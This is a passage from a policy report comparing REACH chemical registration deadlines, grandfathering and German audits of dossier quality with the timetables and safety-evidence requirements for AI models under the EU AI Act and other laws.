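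Staggering did not spread the work evenly. ECHA issued more than three times as many registration numbers for the 2018 deadline as for the 2013 one, and many more of the 2018 registrants were small firms. Staggering did give ECHA time to learn from the earlier rounds. In June 2016, for example, its staff began checking by hand for gaps that the automatic completeness check could not detect, such as a weak justification for omitting a test.

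Test methods also improved while companies waited. In 2015 the EU replaced a standard two-generation animal study of reproductive toxicity with a newer design. In 2016 it made tests on cells or tissue, instead of live animals, the standard for skin and eye irritation. A company that registered in 2018 could therefore use better methods than one that had registered in 2010. This is an argument for delay, but only where someone is improving the methods in the meantime.

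### Testing proposals

A company that submits a testing proposal instead of one of the more demanding studies must describe the study it plans to run and wait for ECHA's decision before starting.

The wait is meant to prevent needless animal experiments. ECHA publishes any proposal for a study on vertebrates and gives others 45 days to send in existing data that would make the study unnecessary. According to ECHA (2016), the EU Ombudsman also required the agency to ask companies for proof that they had considered all alternative methods first.

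Article 43 of REACH set the time limits for ECHA's draft decisions. For a new chemical, the agency had 180 days. For phase-in substances, it had much longer:

| Proposal submitted by | Draft decision due by | Time allowed after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The 2010 deadline | 1 December 2012 | 2 years |
| The 2013 deadline | 1 June 2016 | 3 years |
| The 2018 deadline | 1 June 2022 | 4 years |

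The company and national authorities could then comment on the draft. The final decision set a date for the results.

Suppose a company registered a solvent in November 2010 with a proposal for a 90-day toxicity study. If ECHA used all the time it had to draft a decision, took six months to finalize it and allowed 18 months for the study, the results would have arrived in December 2014. That is four years after the registration and seven and a half years after REACH took effect.

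The regulator can approve or reject a plan, and it can also specify which test to run. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) follows the same procedure under UK REACH, Great Britain's post-Brexit near-copy of the EU law. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* describes a company that submitted one proposal to both regulators. HSE asked for a gene-mutation test on cultured cells, while ECHA asked for a test of DNA damage in live animals. The company ran the animal test for ECHA, and HSE accepted the result as meeting its own requirement.

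With a testing proposal, unlike a simple extension, the regulator knows exactly what is missing and can correct a badly chosen test before the company pays for it. But the regulator's backlog adds to the delay. An AI regulator could avoid much of that delay, because evaluating a model uses no animals and there would be less reason to make a developer wait for permission to start.

### Help before the 2018 deadline

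ECHA expected the last deadline to bring in many small firms that had never registered a chemical. In January 2015 it published a plan that divided registration into seven steps, starting with working out whether the deadline applied and ending with keeping the dossier up to date.

During the first year, ECHA rewrote its web pages in simpler language, issued a leaflet in 23 languages and visited small firms to find out what they needed from its dossier software. It also set up a network of 40 organisations to publicise the deadline. Its first online seminar had 352 live viewers, and people had downloaded the recording more than 2,300 times by the end of January 2016. The second, on how to find other companies registering the same substance, had 283 live viewers and about 500 downloads in its first two and a half months. Fewer network members had helped to publicise that step.

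According to the European Commission's review, ECHA published a registration guide in every EU language, and several governments ran workshops. Registration was still the most common reason companies contacted national REACH helpdesks, at 18% of enquiries.

Even so, in January 2016, more than eight years after REACH took effect, ECHA and the national helpdesks found that many companies, especially small ones, were not yet actively preparing their dossiers. Some were deliberately waiting until late 2016 or early 2017 to decide whether to register. ECHA presumed that many others had not seen the benefit of planning early.

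A firm that was unsure whether a chemical would still be worth selling in 2018 had good reason not to pay for data in 2012. But if it waited until early 2017 to decide, it had little more than a year to prepare its dossier, even though the law had given it much longer. A longer delay therefore does not reliably lead firms to do more work, unless the law also sets tasks along the way. After pre-registration in 2008, REACH set no further milestone for most of these firms before the deadline.

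### How the UK REACH deadlines moved

The EU kept to its three registration dates. The UK government has changed its own dates three times.

UK REACH replaced the EU law in Great Britain on 31 December 2020, while Northern Ireland stayed under EU REACH. Companies in Great Britain that had registered chemicals with ECHA had to register them again with HSE. To keep those chemicals on the market, the government grandfathered the EU registrations.

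HSE's *Recognising your EU REACH registrations under UK REACH (grandfathering)* explains how grandfathering works. A company proves that it held an EU registration, identifies itself and the substance, and describes how it makes and uses the substance. HSE then issues a UK registration number without charging a fee. The deadline for this first step was 30 April 2021, but HSE still accepts late submissions. The company can leave out the hazard data at this stage but must supply it in full by a later deadline.

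The *Summary of responses and government response* (2025) from Defra, the UK environment department, describes how that later deadline has moved. Every date in the table is in October.

| When the government set the dates | Highest tonnages and most hazardous | 100 tonnes or more | All others from 1 tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2021 | 2021 | 2021 |
| 2020 | 2023 | 2025 | 2027 |
| 2023 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
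| After the 2025 consultation | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |

The latest UK REACH deadlines were law by July 2026. The deadline for the first group of chemicals, which includes carcinogens and everything made or imported at 1,000 tonnes or more a year, has slipped by eight years. Companies now have almost nine years from the start of UK REACH to meet it, compared with three and a half under the EU law. They have almost eleven years for the last group, about the same as in the EU. Yet the EU's deadlines had to allow for new testing, while most of the data that British companies need are already in EU dossiers.

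#### The government's reasons

A British company may have to pay again to use those data. In 2023, after businesses complained about the cost, the government postponed the deadlines so that it could design a cheaper procedure, which it calls the alternative transitional registration model. It also wanted time to pass the necessary legislation and then give industry two years to adjust.

By 2025 the government had still not settled the new model, and the first deadline was little more than a year away, so Defra consulted on another postponement. The options were three new sets of dates or keeping the existing ones.

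| Option | Deadlines | Respondents ranking it first |
|---|---|---|
| No change | October 2026, 2028 and 2030 | 3 |
| Option 1, the government's preference | October 2029, 2030 and 2031 | 48 |
| Option 2 | April 2029, 2031 and 2033 | 148 |
| Option 3 | April 2029, 2030 and 2031 | 11 |

These votes mainly show what industry wanted. Of the 210 respondents, 157 were businesses, 32 were trade or industry associations, and only four were campaign groups or charities.

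#### Rushed dossiers or missing data

Businesses argued that more time would help them avoid rushed, poor-quality dossiers. They liked the two-year gaps in Option 2, which would let them spread the cost and learn from earlier rounds. Many also worried about a shortage of consultants and laboratory capacity.

Campaign groups replied that Option 2 would needlessly prolong the period without safety data and make it harder for the regulator to act promptly. They preferred Option 3. They also wanted the first deadline to cover every substance with a mandatory hazard classification, whatever its tonnage.

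Neither side had much evidence about dossier quality. The businesses' argument assumes that firms would use extra time to prepare, and ECHA's experience before 2018 gives some reason to doubt this. British firms have another reason to wait, because they do not yet know what the new model will require. The government expects it to require much less information than EU REACH does, so a company that bought a full set of data early, to meet the 2023 deadline that the government set in 2020, may have paid for more than it will need to submit.

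The government chose Option 1 because its later first deadline left more time to finish the new model, and its one-year gaps between deadlines would bring in the last data sooner than Option 2. Defra reasoned that two-year gaps were no longer necessary, since they were originally meant to give firms time to negotiate access to EU data. It agreed with businesses that more time would improve dossiers, but noted that this was true of all three postponements.

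The effect on the regulator is clearer. According to HSE, most of the dossiers it had received by the end of 2025 "contained little data" because of the transitional rules. HSE therefore concentrated its compliance checks on chemicals that nobody had registered in the EU before 2021, which do not get the extra time. It had received 116 dossiers for these chemicals, checked 51 and asked for more data in 11 cases. It did not yet have data to check for the much larger group of grandfathered chemicals.

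British workers still get safety information, because employers and suppliers must provide safety data sheets and labels, and ECHA publishes some of its data. But the UK no longer has full access to EU dossiers, so HSE can lack a study that a company submitted to ECHA years ago.

### The EU timetable for AI models

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives three later dates for these models:

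- On 2 August 2025, the duties began to apply to newly released models.
- On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce them.
- By 2 August 2027, providers must comply for models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025.

The duties were legally binding during the year without penalties. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most providers of the most advanced models signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, received information from providers and discussed with them how to improve their risk assessments.

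The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents and access to models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that did nothing during the first year could be fined as soon as that year ended. This gave firms a reason to prepare that they would not have had if a grace period of the same length had been followed by more time to adjust.

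The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also contain a loose form of conditional deferral. A provider that was training or planning a model in August 2025 and expected difficulty complying was supposed to tell the AI Office how and when it would do so. The Commission promised particular consideration for firms releasing their first model with systemic risk. It also said it would make allowance for the shortage of established outside evaluators and for inconsistencies in their methods.

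This arrangement is weaker than a REACH testing proposal because the guidelines do not require the AI Office to approve the provider's plan, choose the test or set a binding date for the result. They leave those matters to cooperation between the AI Office and the provider.

#### Models already on the market

The AI Act sets a single deadline for all models released before 2 August 2025. Their providers must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2027, according to the legal text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. The Act does not require anything like pre-registration in exchange for the extra time.

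Some gaps will remain after that, because the European Commission will not require a provider to retrain an older model when a past action is impossible to correct, when information about the training data is unavailable, or when retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify these gaps in its copyright policy and its summary of the training data. This concession concerns how a developer built the model. A developer that still has the model can run new safety tests at any time, so there is less reason for grandfathering to delay them.

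### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act a few days before a large set of duties was due to begin. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

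| Rules | Original start | Start now | Products already on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Mostly exempt until a significant design change |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Mostly exempt until a significant design change |
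| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Had to comply by 2 December 2026 |

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards for high-risk systems and in setting up the national authorities that would supervise them. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs too much. The UK had similarly postponed its chemical deadlines because the government had not finished the rules that companies were supposed to follow.

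Standards for general-purpose models were not ready in 2025 either. The code of practice gave developers a temporary way to show compliance, which probably made it easier to keep the dates. By July 2026 the duties for these models had also been in force for almost a year, so a postponement would have meant suspending them.

The Omnibus also enlarged the group of grandfathered systems. The amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new start date. The preamble to the Omnibus adds that once a supplier has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A company that first sells a recruitment system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that design without meeting the high-risk requirements, which it would have had to meet from the start under the original timetable.

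High-risk systems meant for public authorities are an exception, because their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. For other systems, a 16-month postponement can become a permanent exemption.

### South Korea and the US states

South Korea gave operators a grace period, followed by a period without fines. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. The science ministry then said it would not impose fines for at least a year. Operators still have to comply during that time, as providers in the EU did from August 2025. Unlike the EU, which wrote its enforcement date into the AI Act, the Korean ministry left itself room to extend the pause.

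California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it. It has no separate deadline for older models. Developers must publish a report for new frontier models and for substantially modified versions of existing ones, so a model released before the law took effect needs no report unless its developer substantially modifies it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027, so developers have about a year to prepare.

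### Delay and the life of a product

Companies sell many chemicals for decades. A substance on the market in 1981 with a 2018 registration deadline had been on sale for at least 37 years by then. The eleven-year wait did damage if the substance was harmful, but data submitted at the end could still protect people for as long as companies kept selling it.

AI developers replace their products much faster. To estimate how many successors a model will have before a duty takes effect, divide the length of the delay by the average time between releases. At three hypothetical paces, that gives:

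| Pace of releases | Successors in one year without penalties | Successors in two years of grandfathering |
|---|---|---|
| One model a month | 12 | 24 |
| One model every three months | 4 | 8 |
| One model every six months | 2 | 4 |

Even if its provider released a new model only every six months, a model that came out just before 2 August 2025 would have four successors by the provider's compliance deadline. An evaluation submitted then might accurately describe a model that few people use.

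Grandfathering old AI models is less risky than grandfathering old chemicals in one respect. Older substances made up nearly all the volume on the market when the EU adopted REACH, whereas old AI models lose users as better ones appear, and the AI Act's duties apply to newly developed models from their release. Models whose weights (parameters) are available for download are an exception, because people can keep using and modifying them long after their developers have replaced them.

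A successor may also share its predecessor's later deadline. The European Commission treats as one model everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run, the initial training that gives a model its general abilities. Its guidelines apply the 2027 date to a grandfathered model throughout its life. On this reading, a developer that released a model in July 2025 could train it much further in 2026, sell it under a new name and still have until August 2027 to comply.

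The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Later training can also add a great deal of capability. For high-risk systems, the Act ends the exemption when a provider significantly changes the design. A similar rule for general-purpose models would require developers to evaluate a heavily retrained model at the time of the change, while people are still using that version.

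## The quality of the safety data in REACH dossiers

A long deadline is easier to justify if companies use the time to produce better data. The most detailed evidence on this comes from an audit of nearly 3,900 REACH dossiers by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) for the German Environment Agency (UBA). On average, BfR found the information formally acceptable for 34% of endpoints in the top tonnage band, which companies had to register by 2010, and for 45% in the band below, which they had to register by 2013. It could not assess about a third of endpoints in each band, because REACH lets companies meet a data requirement in ways that only an expert can judge.

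### What a company can submit for one endpoint

Repeated-dose toxicity is the harm a substance does when a person or animal takes it in day after day. From 100 tonnes a year, the standard requirement for this endpoint is a study that gives rodents the substance for 90 days. A company can submit that study or one of five alternatives:

| Kind of evidence | What goes in the dossier | Main conditions |
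|---|---|---|
| Standard study | A summary of a 90-day test on the substance itself | The laboratory followed an official method or an accepted equivalent |
| Read-across | A study of a similar substance | The company explains the similarity, and the study lasted about as long as the standard one or longer |
| Computer prediction | The output of a model that estimates toxicity from chemical structure | Scientists have validated the model, and it covers substances of this type |
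| Weight of evidence | Two or more pieces of information that may be too weak to stand alone | The company explains how it weighed them |
| Waiver | A reason for not testing | The reason is one that REACH allows |
| Testing proposal | A plan for the study | ECHA has to approve it |

The official method for a standard study is usually an EU test method or the matching guideline from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The company marks one or more studies as the "key study" for the endpoint and scores each study's reliability from 1 to 4, where 1 and 2 count as reliable.

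For read-across, the company can argue that two substances share a chemical group, that they break down into the same products, or that toxicity changes in a steady pattern across a chemical family. It can seek a waiver if a test is technically impossible, for instance because the substance explodes on contact with water; if exposure is negligible, as with a chemical permanently sealed inside a product; or if the substance meets an exemption written for that endpoint. To use one exemption from the 90-day study, the company has to address all of these conditions: the substance is unreactive, insoluble and impossible to inhale, there is no sign that the body absorbs it, and few people come into contact with it.

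A dossier with few new tests can still be good. BfR stresses that companies must look for alternatives to animal tests and use them where they can. But alternatives are much harder to check. An assessor can quickly confirm that a company cited the right OECD guideline, while deciding whether two solvents act the same way in the liver takes a toxicologist.

### How the German audits worked

BfR published its results in three reports. Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015) wrote the first, *REACH Compliance*. They set out to screen 1,932 dossiers for phase-in substances made or imported at 1,000 tonnes a year or more, and evaluated 1,814, using the versions on file in March 2014. For each endpoint, they used a decision tree to check whether the dossier contained an accepted study and, if not, what the company had supplied in its place. They then labelled the entry compliant, non-compliant,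 a testing proposal or "complex".

"Complex" meant only that the auditors could not reach a conclusion with the methods and time they had, for example because the company had used read-across or an older study that followed no official guideline. Evidence with this label could therefore be either good or bad.

In this first screening, 58% of dossiers failed on at least one endpoint. Another 42% had no clear failure but at least one unresolved endpoint, and one dossier passed on every endpoint.

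Those figures look worse than the results for single endpoints, where only about 11% of entries in this tonnage band failed the screening. If those failures had been spread at random over eight endpoints per dossier, about 61% of dossiers would have had at least one. Most failing dossiers fell short on just one or two endpoints.

#### Resolving the unresolved entries

The second report, *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017), checked the waivers and adaptations in 6,923 of the unresolved entries against the formal rules. For read-across, it looked for a suitable study of the similar substance and the kind of justification REACH asks for, but did not investigate whether the two substances behave alike.

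| Entries rechecked | Compliant | Non-compliant | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human health | 32% | 42% | about 26% |
| Environment | 15% | 24% | 61% |
| All | 24% | 33% | 43% |

After a final round of closer checks on weight-of-evidence arguments and some other hard cases, the share of non-compliant entries in the top band ranged from 12% to 61%, depending on the endpoint.

Oertel and colleagues also compared the material laboratories had tested with the substance the company had registered. Among key studies not declared as read-across, the two matched in 66% and did not match in 28%, and the remaining 6% were unclear. A study of the wrong material may provide little information about the registered substance, even if the laboratory ran it well.

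The problem was mostly with substances of unknown or variable composition, which include many petroleum products. Between 41% and 66% of their key studies had a potential mismatch, depending on the endpoint, compared with 3% to 18% for substances with one main constituent. Some companies had probably meant to use read-across but failed to label it. A single dossier often contained several mismatched studies, so the problem affected only 10% to 18% of dossiers for any one endpoint.

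#### The band from 100 to 1,000 tonnes

The third report, *REACH Compliance*, covers the middle band. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) screened 2,053 dossiers that companies had submitted by March 2017, then put a random sample of 500 through the formal check and the closer review as well. The endpoints were again repeated-dose toxicity, mutagenicity (damage to genes), harm to the developing fetus, harm to reproduction, breakdown by living organisms, breakdown by other processes, build-up in living things and toxicity to aquatic life.

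In all three audits, "compliant" has a narrower meaning than it does after an ECHA compliance check, because the BfR teams mostly tested whether the paperwork met the formal rules and left ECHA to judge its scientific merit. "Non-compliant" can mean either that a company has no data or that it has good data but explained them badly.

### The chemical industry's objections

The German chemical industry association, VCI (2015), called the criticism in the first report largely unjustified. It agreed that authorities should penalise companies that deliberately submit incomplete dossiers, but argued that existing penalties were enough and that the audit had not shown a wider failure.

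VCI's best point concerned the alternatives to animal tests. A company that used read-across exactly as the law intends could score "complex" at best, and the public then read that only one dossier in 1,814 had passed. VCI overstated this slightly, because the screening did accept some clear exemptions, such as leaving out a biodegradation test for an inorganic substance. But the "one dossier" figure reflects the screening method at least as much as the dossiers, so it is a poor measure of their quality.

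The second report partly answers the objection. When the auditors judged alternatives by the rules that apply to them, more entries failed than passed. The evidence in the unresolved group was therefore not mostly sound, at least where the auditors could resolve it.

VCI also complained that the auditors had judged dossiers written for 2010 by guidance from 2014. In 2010 much of ECHA's guidance and software was still unfinished, and standards for waivers and read-across came later. It would be unfair to call a company careless for missing a standard that did not yet exist, but authorities in 2014 still had to work with whatever was in the dossier, and REACH expects companies to keep it up to date. VCI said that companies add new safety findings immediately and leave changes of format for later. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2018), which accompanied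 its review of REACH, companies had never updated about 64% of registrations by May 2016, though some companies may have had nothing new to add.

A third complaint was that automated screening checked only certain fields and missed information elsewhere in the file, for example in the chemical safety report. For the middle band, the auditors also consulted attached reports and justifications where an endpoint required it, so the complaint is weaker there.

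VCI, which represents chemical companies and so had a stake in the argument, warned in turn that separate audits by national agencies could serve political interests. A later review for the German Environment Agency found that most of the REACH documents it covered named dossier quality as a main weakness of the system. The exception was industry's own position papers.

### Repeated-dose toxicity in the middle band

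The figures for one endpoint show how a requirement for a 90-day study turned into a mixture of studies, arguments and plans. Oertel and colleagues sorted the 2,053 entries for repeated-dose toxicity like this:

| Result of the screening | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A valid long-term study in rodents | 307 | 15.0% |
| Neither a study nor an acceptable substitute | 179 | 8.7% |
| A testing proposal | 191 | 9.3% |
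| Further analysis needed | 1,376 | 67.0% |

Of the 1,376 entries that needed more analysis, 1,270 used an adaptation or waiver. Another 84 contained a study that followed a non-standard method. The rest had other complications, such as a study that was too short or used a non-rodent species.

Among the 500 dossiers that went through every stage, 291 had adaptations or waivers for this endpoint that needed checking. Some contained more than one, which made 295 records in all:

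| Type of record | Number | Met the formal rules | Failed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-across | 151 | 116 | 11 | 24 |
| Weight of evidence | 47 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Waiver with no clear legal basis | 47 | 0 | 25 | 22 |
| Waiver under the rules for this endpoint | 35 | 10 | 21 | 4 |
| Waiver for low exposure | 14 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Computer prediction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Companies did much better with read-across than with waivers. A common mistake in waivers was to argue that the 90-day study was unnecessary because a 28-day study had found no toxicity. Under REACH, that argument is valid only if the company also shows that the substance is unreactive and insoluble, among other conditions. The 90-day study is required because some damage takes longer than 28 days to appear.

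Weight-of-evidence arguments often failed because they included a poorly documented read-across or computer prediction. Of the 17 that passed, 14 included a study that was good enough on its own, and the other three passed on the combined evidence.

At the end of the process, 45% of the 500 entries were compliant, 26% were non-compliant, about 17% were still unresolved and nearly 12% were testing proposals. The report's summary gives a compliance rate of 57% for this endpoint because it counts testing proposals as compliant. This is legally correct, since a company may submit a plan for testing, but 45% is the better figure for someone who wants to know what the substance does.

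Even within that 45%, few entries relied on direct tests. The screening found a valid long-term rodent study of the substance itself in 77 of the 500 dossiers (about 15%). Most of the other compliant entries relied on read-across, and the auditors had not assessed the scientific case for it.

### Where the gaps were

Repeated-dose toxicity was one of the better endpoints. Across the eight endpoints in the middle band, on average 45% of entries were compliant, 24% were non-compliant and 31% remained unresolved. These averages again count testing proposals as compliant.

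The screening found that only 12% of entries had an accepted guideline test as the key study. In 57%, the company relied on a waiver or adaptation. Some adaptations contained guideline studies of other substances, so the dossiers drew on more standard testing than the 12% suggests.

Toxicity to aquatic life had the highest failure rate, at 46%. In about a quarter of all entries for this endpoint, the company had overlooked properties of its substance that call for long-term tests, such as poor solubility in water. The company would normally have had the solubility figure already, so it had failed to apply the rules to data in the same dossier.

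Mutagenicity had the highest non-compliance rate of the health endpoints, at 32% of entries. The screening classed 283 of the 2,053 entries as failures, and 141 of those failed because they lacked a gene-mutation test on mammalian cells. Laboratories run that test on cultured cells, so a wish to spare animals does not explain why companies left it out.

Only 9% of entries for reproductive toxicity failed, the lowest figure for any endpoint, but 76% were unresolved, so the low failure rate means little. In this band, REACH requires the large reproduction study only if other results point to a problem, and the auditors did not have time to search each dossier for signs of one.

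In the top band, where the requirements are stricter, Oertel and colleagues estimated that about 900 of the 1,814 dossiers had potential gaps in their information on harm to the developing fetus, and about 670 had potential gaps on reproduction. They warned against reading these as counts of missing animal tests. A company could close some of these gaps by explaining its read-across properly.

A gap in the data for one endpoint can also undermine other parts of the dossier. To estimate the risk to a river, for instance, a company needs to know how toxic a substance is to aquatic life and how quickly it breaks down. In the middle-band sample, 319 dossiers contained an environmental exposure assessment that needed a closer check, but only 35 of them had compliant data on aquatic toxicity and both kinds of breakdown. The auditors passed one of those 35 assessments, failed eight and could not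 resolve 26, which is too small a sample to support a failure rate.

### Comparing the 2010 and 2013 groups

Companies in the middle band had two and a half years longer to register than those in the top band, and their dossiers did better in the audits:

| | 1,000 tonnes and up | 100 to 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Registration deadline | November 2010 | May 2013 |
| Date of the dossiers in the audit | March 2014 | March 2017 |
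| Compliant entries | 34% | 45% |
| Non-compliant entries | 33% | 24% |
| Unresolved entries | about 33% | 31% |
| Read-across that met the formal rules | 52% | 61% |

The auditors looked at each group's dossiers between three and four years after its deadline, so neither column shows what companies had submitted on the day of the deadline. Both groups therefore had a similar time to make corrections, though the middle band had about six months more.

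Oertel and colleagues discuss several reasons for the difference, and a longer wait before registration is not the most convincing of them.

#### Lighter requirements

The middle band has easier requirements for two of the eight endpoints. For harm to the developing fetus, companies must supply studies in two species in the top band but only one in the middle band. The compliant share for this endpoint was 19% in the top band and 56% in the middle band.

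By a rough calculation, lighter requirements explain a good part of the improvement, but less than half. An average gain of 11 percentage points over eight endpoints adds up to 88 points. Harm to the developing fetus accounts for 37 of them. Reproductive toxicity, the other endpoint whose requirements differ between the bands, contributes nothing because its compliant share did not rise. The six endpoints with the same requirements in both bands must therefore have gained at least 51 points in total, or between eight and nine points each on average.

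#### Changes in the audit

The auditors also changed their methods between the two bands. In the top band, they failed an entry if the laboratory had tested a different material and the company had not labelled the study as read-across. In the middle band, they first looked for a read-across justification elsewhere in the dossier. This more lenient approach would have lowered the failure rate, but it probably does not account for the whole fall of nine points, because the original screening failed only about 11% of top-band entries for any reason.

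The auditors also examined more of the difficult cases in the middle band. They closely reviewed all eight endpoints there, compared with only four in the top band, and assessed computer predictions for every endpoint instead of two. This extra review turns some unresolved entries into passes and others into failures, so it could explain some of the rise in compliance but would not by itself reduce the number of failures.

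#### A different mix of substances

The top band did better than the middle band on biodegradation, with 56% of entries compliant compared with 50%. This is partly because inorganic substances, which are exempt from biodegradation tests, made up about 21% of the top band and less than 12% of the middle band.

It may have helped the middle band elsewhere. Products of variable composition caused most of the mismatches between tested and registered materials. If these products are more common among the highest-volume chemicals, as seems likely for petroleum products, they would have lowered the top band's results.

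#### Better guidance on read-across

The initial screening passed about a quarter of entries in both bands. The bands differed only after the auditors examined adaptations and waivers, which raised the compliant share by 21 percentage points in the middle band and 11 in the top. Companies in the middle band, which had the later deadline, submitted substitutes for tests that came closer to meeting the rules, or at least the auditors could pass more of them. These companies do not seem to have supplied many more standard tests.

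The auditors suggest that guidance helped. ECHA published its framework for assessing read-across in 2015, after the auditors had collected the top-band dossiers and before they collected the middle-band ones. This timing fits the rise in acceptable read-across from 52% in the top band to 61% in the middle band.

But the framework also came out two years after the 2013 deadline, so companies in the middle band could not have used it when they first registered. If it improved their dossiers, it did so through later updates, and companies in the top band were free to make the same updates after the auditors had taken their sample. The benefit would then have come from clearer instructions and continued pressure to revise, which a regulator can provide without postponing anyone's deadline.

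The longer wait may still have helped in other ways. Consultants and companies had learned from the 2010 round, and some firms registered in both rounds. To separate these effects, someone would need to audit the top-band dossiers as of March 2017 with the methods used for the middle band. Without that comparison, the German figures are good evidence that the later dossiers were formally better, but weak evidence that the extra time was the reason.

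#### The 2018 group

The German audits stop before the last deadline, in 2018, so they do not cover the companies that waited longest. The upward trend may not have continued, because many more of the 2018 registrants were small firms, and ECHA had found many of them unprepared two years before the deadline.

A higher compliance rate for this group would also be hard to interpret. Below 100 tonnes, REACH does not require a 90-day study or a full study of harm to the developing fetus. The authorities could therefore know much less about a chemical in this group with a fully compliant dossier than about one in the top band whose dossier fails on a few endpoints.

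### Improvement since 2007

The audits checked whether dossiers complied with the law. A study funded by the European Commission compared them with what existed before REACH, and its results were more encouraging.

In 2006, researchers chose 237 substances to represent the chemicals on the EU market and developed two scores for each. The Risk Score estimates the risk a substance poses, and the Quality Score rates the data behind that estimate. They recalculated both scores after five years and again after ten. The second update, *REACH baseline study 10 years update* (Bunke, Oltmanns and colleagues, 2017), used registrations up to September 2015, including confidential data from the dossiers.

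For this update, the researchers examined 94 of the substances in detail. According to the European Commission, data quality was clearly better than in 2012, and especially 2007. It had improved for risks to workers, consumers, the environment and people exposed through the environment. Companies had written a chemical safety report for 76 of the 94 substances, and the law did not require one for the other 18. Of the 76 reports, 57 estimated workers' exposure to the substance, and the other 19 did not have to.

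These results are compatible with the German ones. Before REACH, authorities had little data on most older chemicals, so a dossier could be a large improvement and still fall short on two or three endpoints. ECHA reported in 2016 that quality had improved but that poor data still limited the usefulness of some dossiers.

The baseline study provides stronger evidence that the data improved than that REACH caused the improvement. It followed the same set of substances from before the law, which the German audits could not do. But it had no comparison group of chemicals outside REACH, and some data would probably have improved anyway as test methods and other countries' programmes developed. Its Risk Scores also fell, but these are calculated values and are not direct evidence that fewer people were harmed.

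The study provides little evidence about the order of the deadlines. Its data end in 2015, and the detailed sample consisted mostly of high-volume chemicals, with fewer from the middle range and some that researchers picked because they were already of high concern.

The Commission's review also suggests that registration produced useful information. Registration led to stricter classifications for cancer, genetic damage or harm to reproduction for more than 700 substances. This seems to have happened mainly because companies better understood the hazardous components and impurities in their products, rather than because of new animal tests. In these cases, the duty to compile a dossier was useful partly because it made companies examine their products properly.

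### How far to trust studies that companies submit

Under REACH, a company selects the safety studies, summarises them and scores their reliability, even though it has a financial interest in studies that find no harm. The scoring scale comes from a 1997 paper by Klimisch and colleagues. When a company gives its own key study a 1 or a 2, it is in effect telling the regulator that the study is sound.

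The German auditors mostly relied on companies' own assessments of study quality. They set aside key studies that companies had scored 3 or 4. If a study had a better score and cited an accepted guideline, they counted it as standard information. They did not examine departures from the guideline that companies reported. A seriously flawed study could therefore pass if its summary cited the right method and the company had given it a good score.

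Official guidelines limit what a company can do by fixing much of a study's design in advance, including its length and what the laboratory has to measure. This makes it harder to arrange a test that will miss an effect. The guidelines leave more room for judgement in deciding whether a small change in an animal's liver is harmful, and in choosing what to put in the summary.

Relying on guidelines can also favour the studies that companies commission over independent work that might contradict them. University scientists often design experiments to answer a research question, and their studies may not follow an official method. The German auditors left such studies unresolved because each one would have needed individual review, and a busy regulator may be tempted to do the same.

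Read-across provides the clearest sign that formal checks are too lenient. Oertel and colleagues found that 61% of the read-across records in the middle band met the formal rules. Citing a 2016 article by Ball and colleagues on good read-across practice, they acknowledge that ECHA accepts a smaller share when it evaluates dossiers, which they attribute to its more in-depth assessments. Some of the arguments that passed the formal check would therefore have failed on scientific grounds.

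The audits do not show whether companies bias their studies, because the auditors never compared company studies with independent studies of the same substance. Making that comparison would require more than the study summaries in the dossiers. A read-across argument can fail without any bias because the chemistry is uncertain, and the 700 stricter classifications show that companies do report unwelcome findings about their own products.

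## The quality of the evidence on frontier AI models

The German auditors could check a chemical dossier against a fixed list of endpoints and official test methods. The nearest AI equivalent is a list of four risks in the EU's Code of Practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the Code must assess all four, but they choose their own tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared nine leading companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026 and found that four had published no assessment of dangerous capabilities for their flagship model.

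### What developers write and who can read it

A safety framework sets out a company's general policy on severe risks, including its capability thresholds, while a system card covers one model.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three common arguments. A developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had that ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

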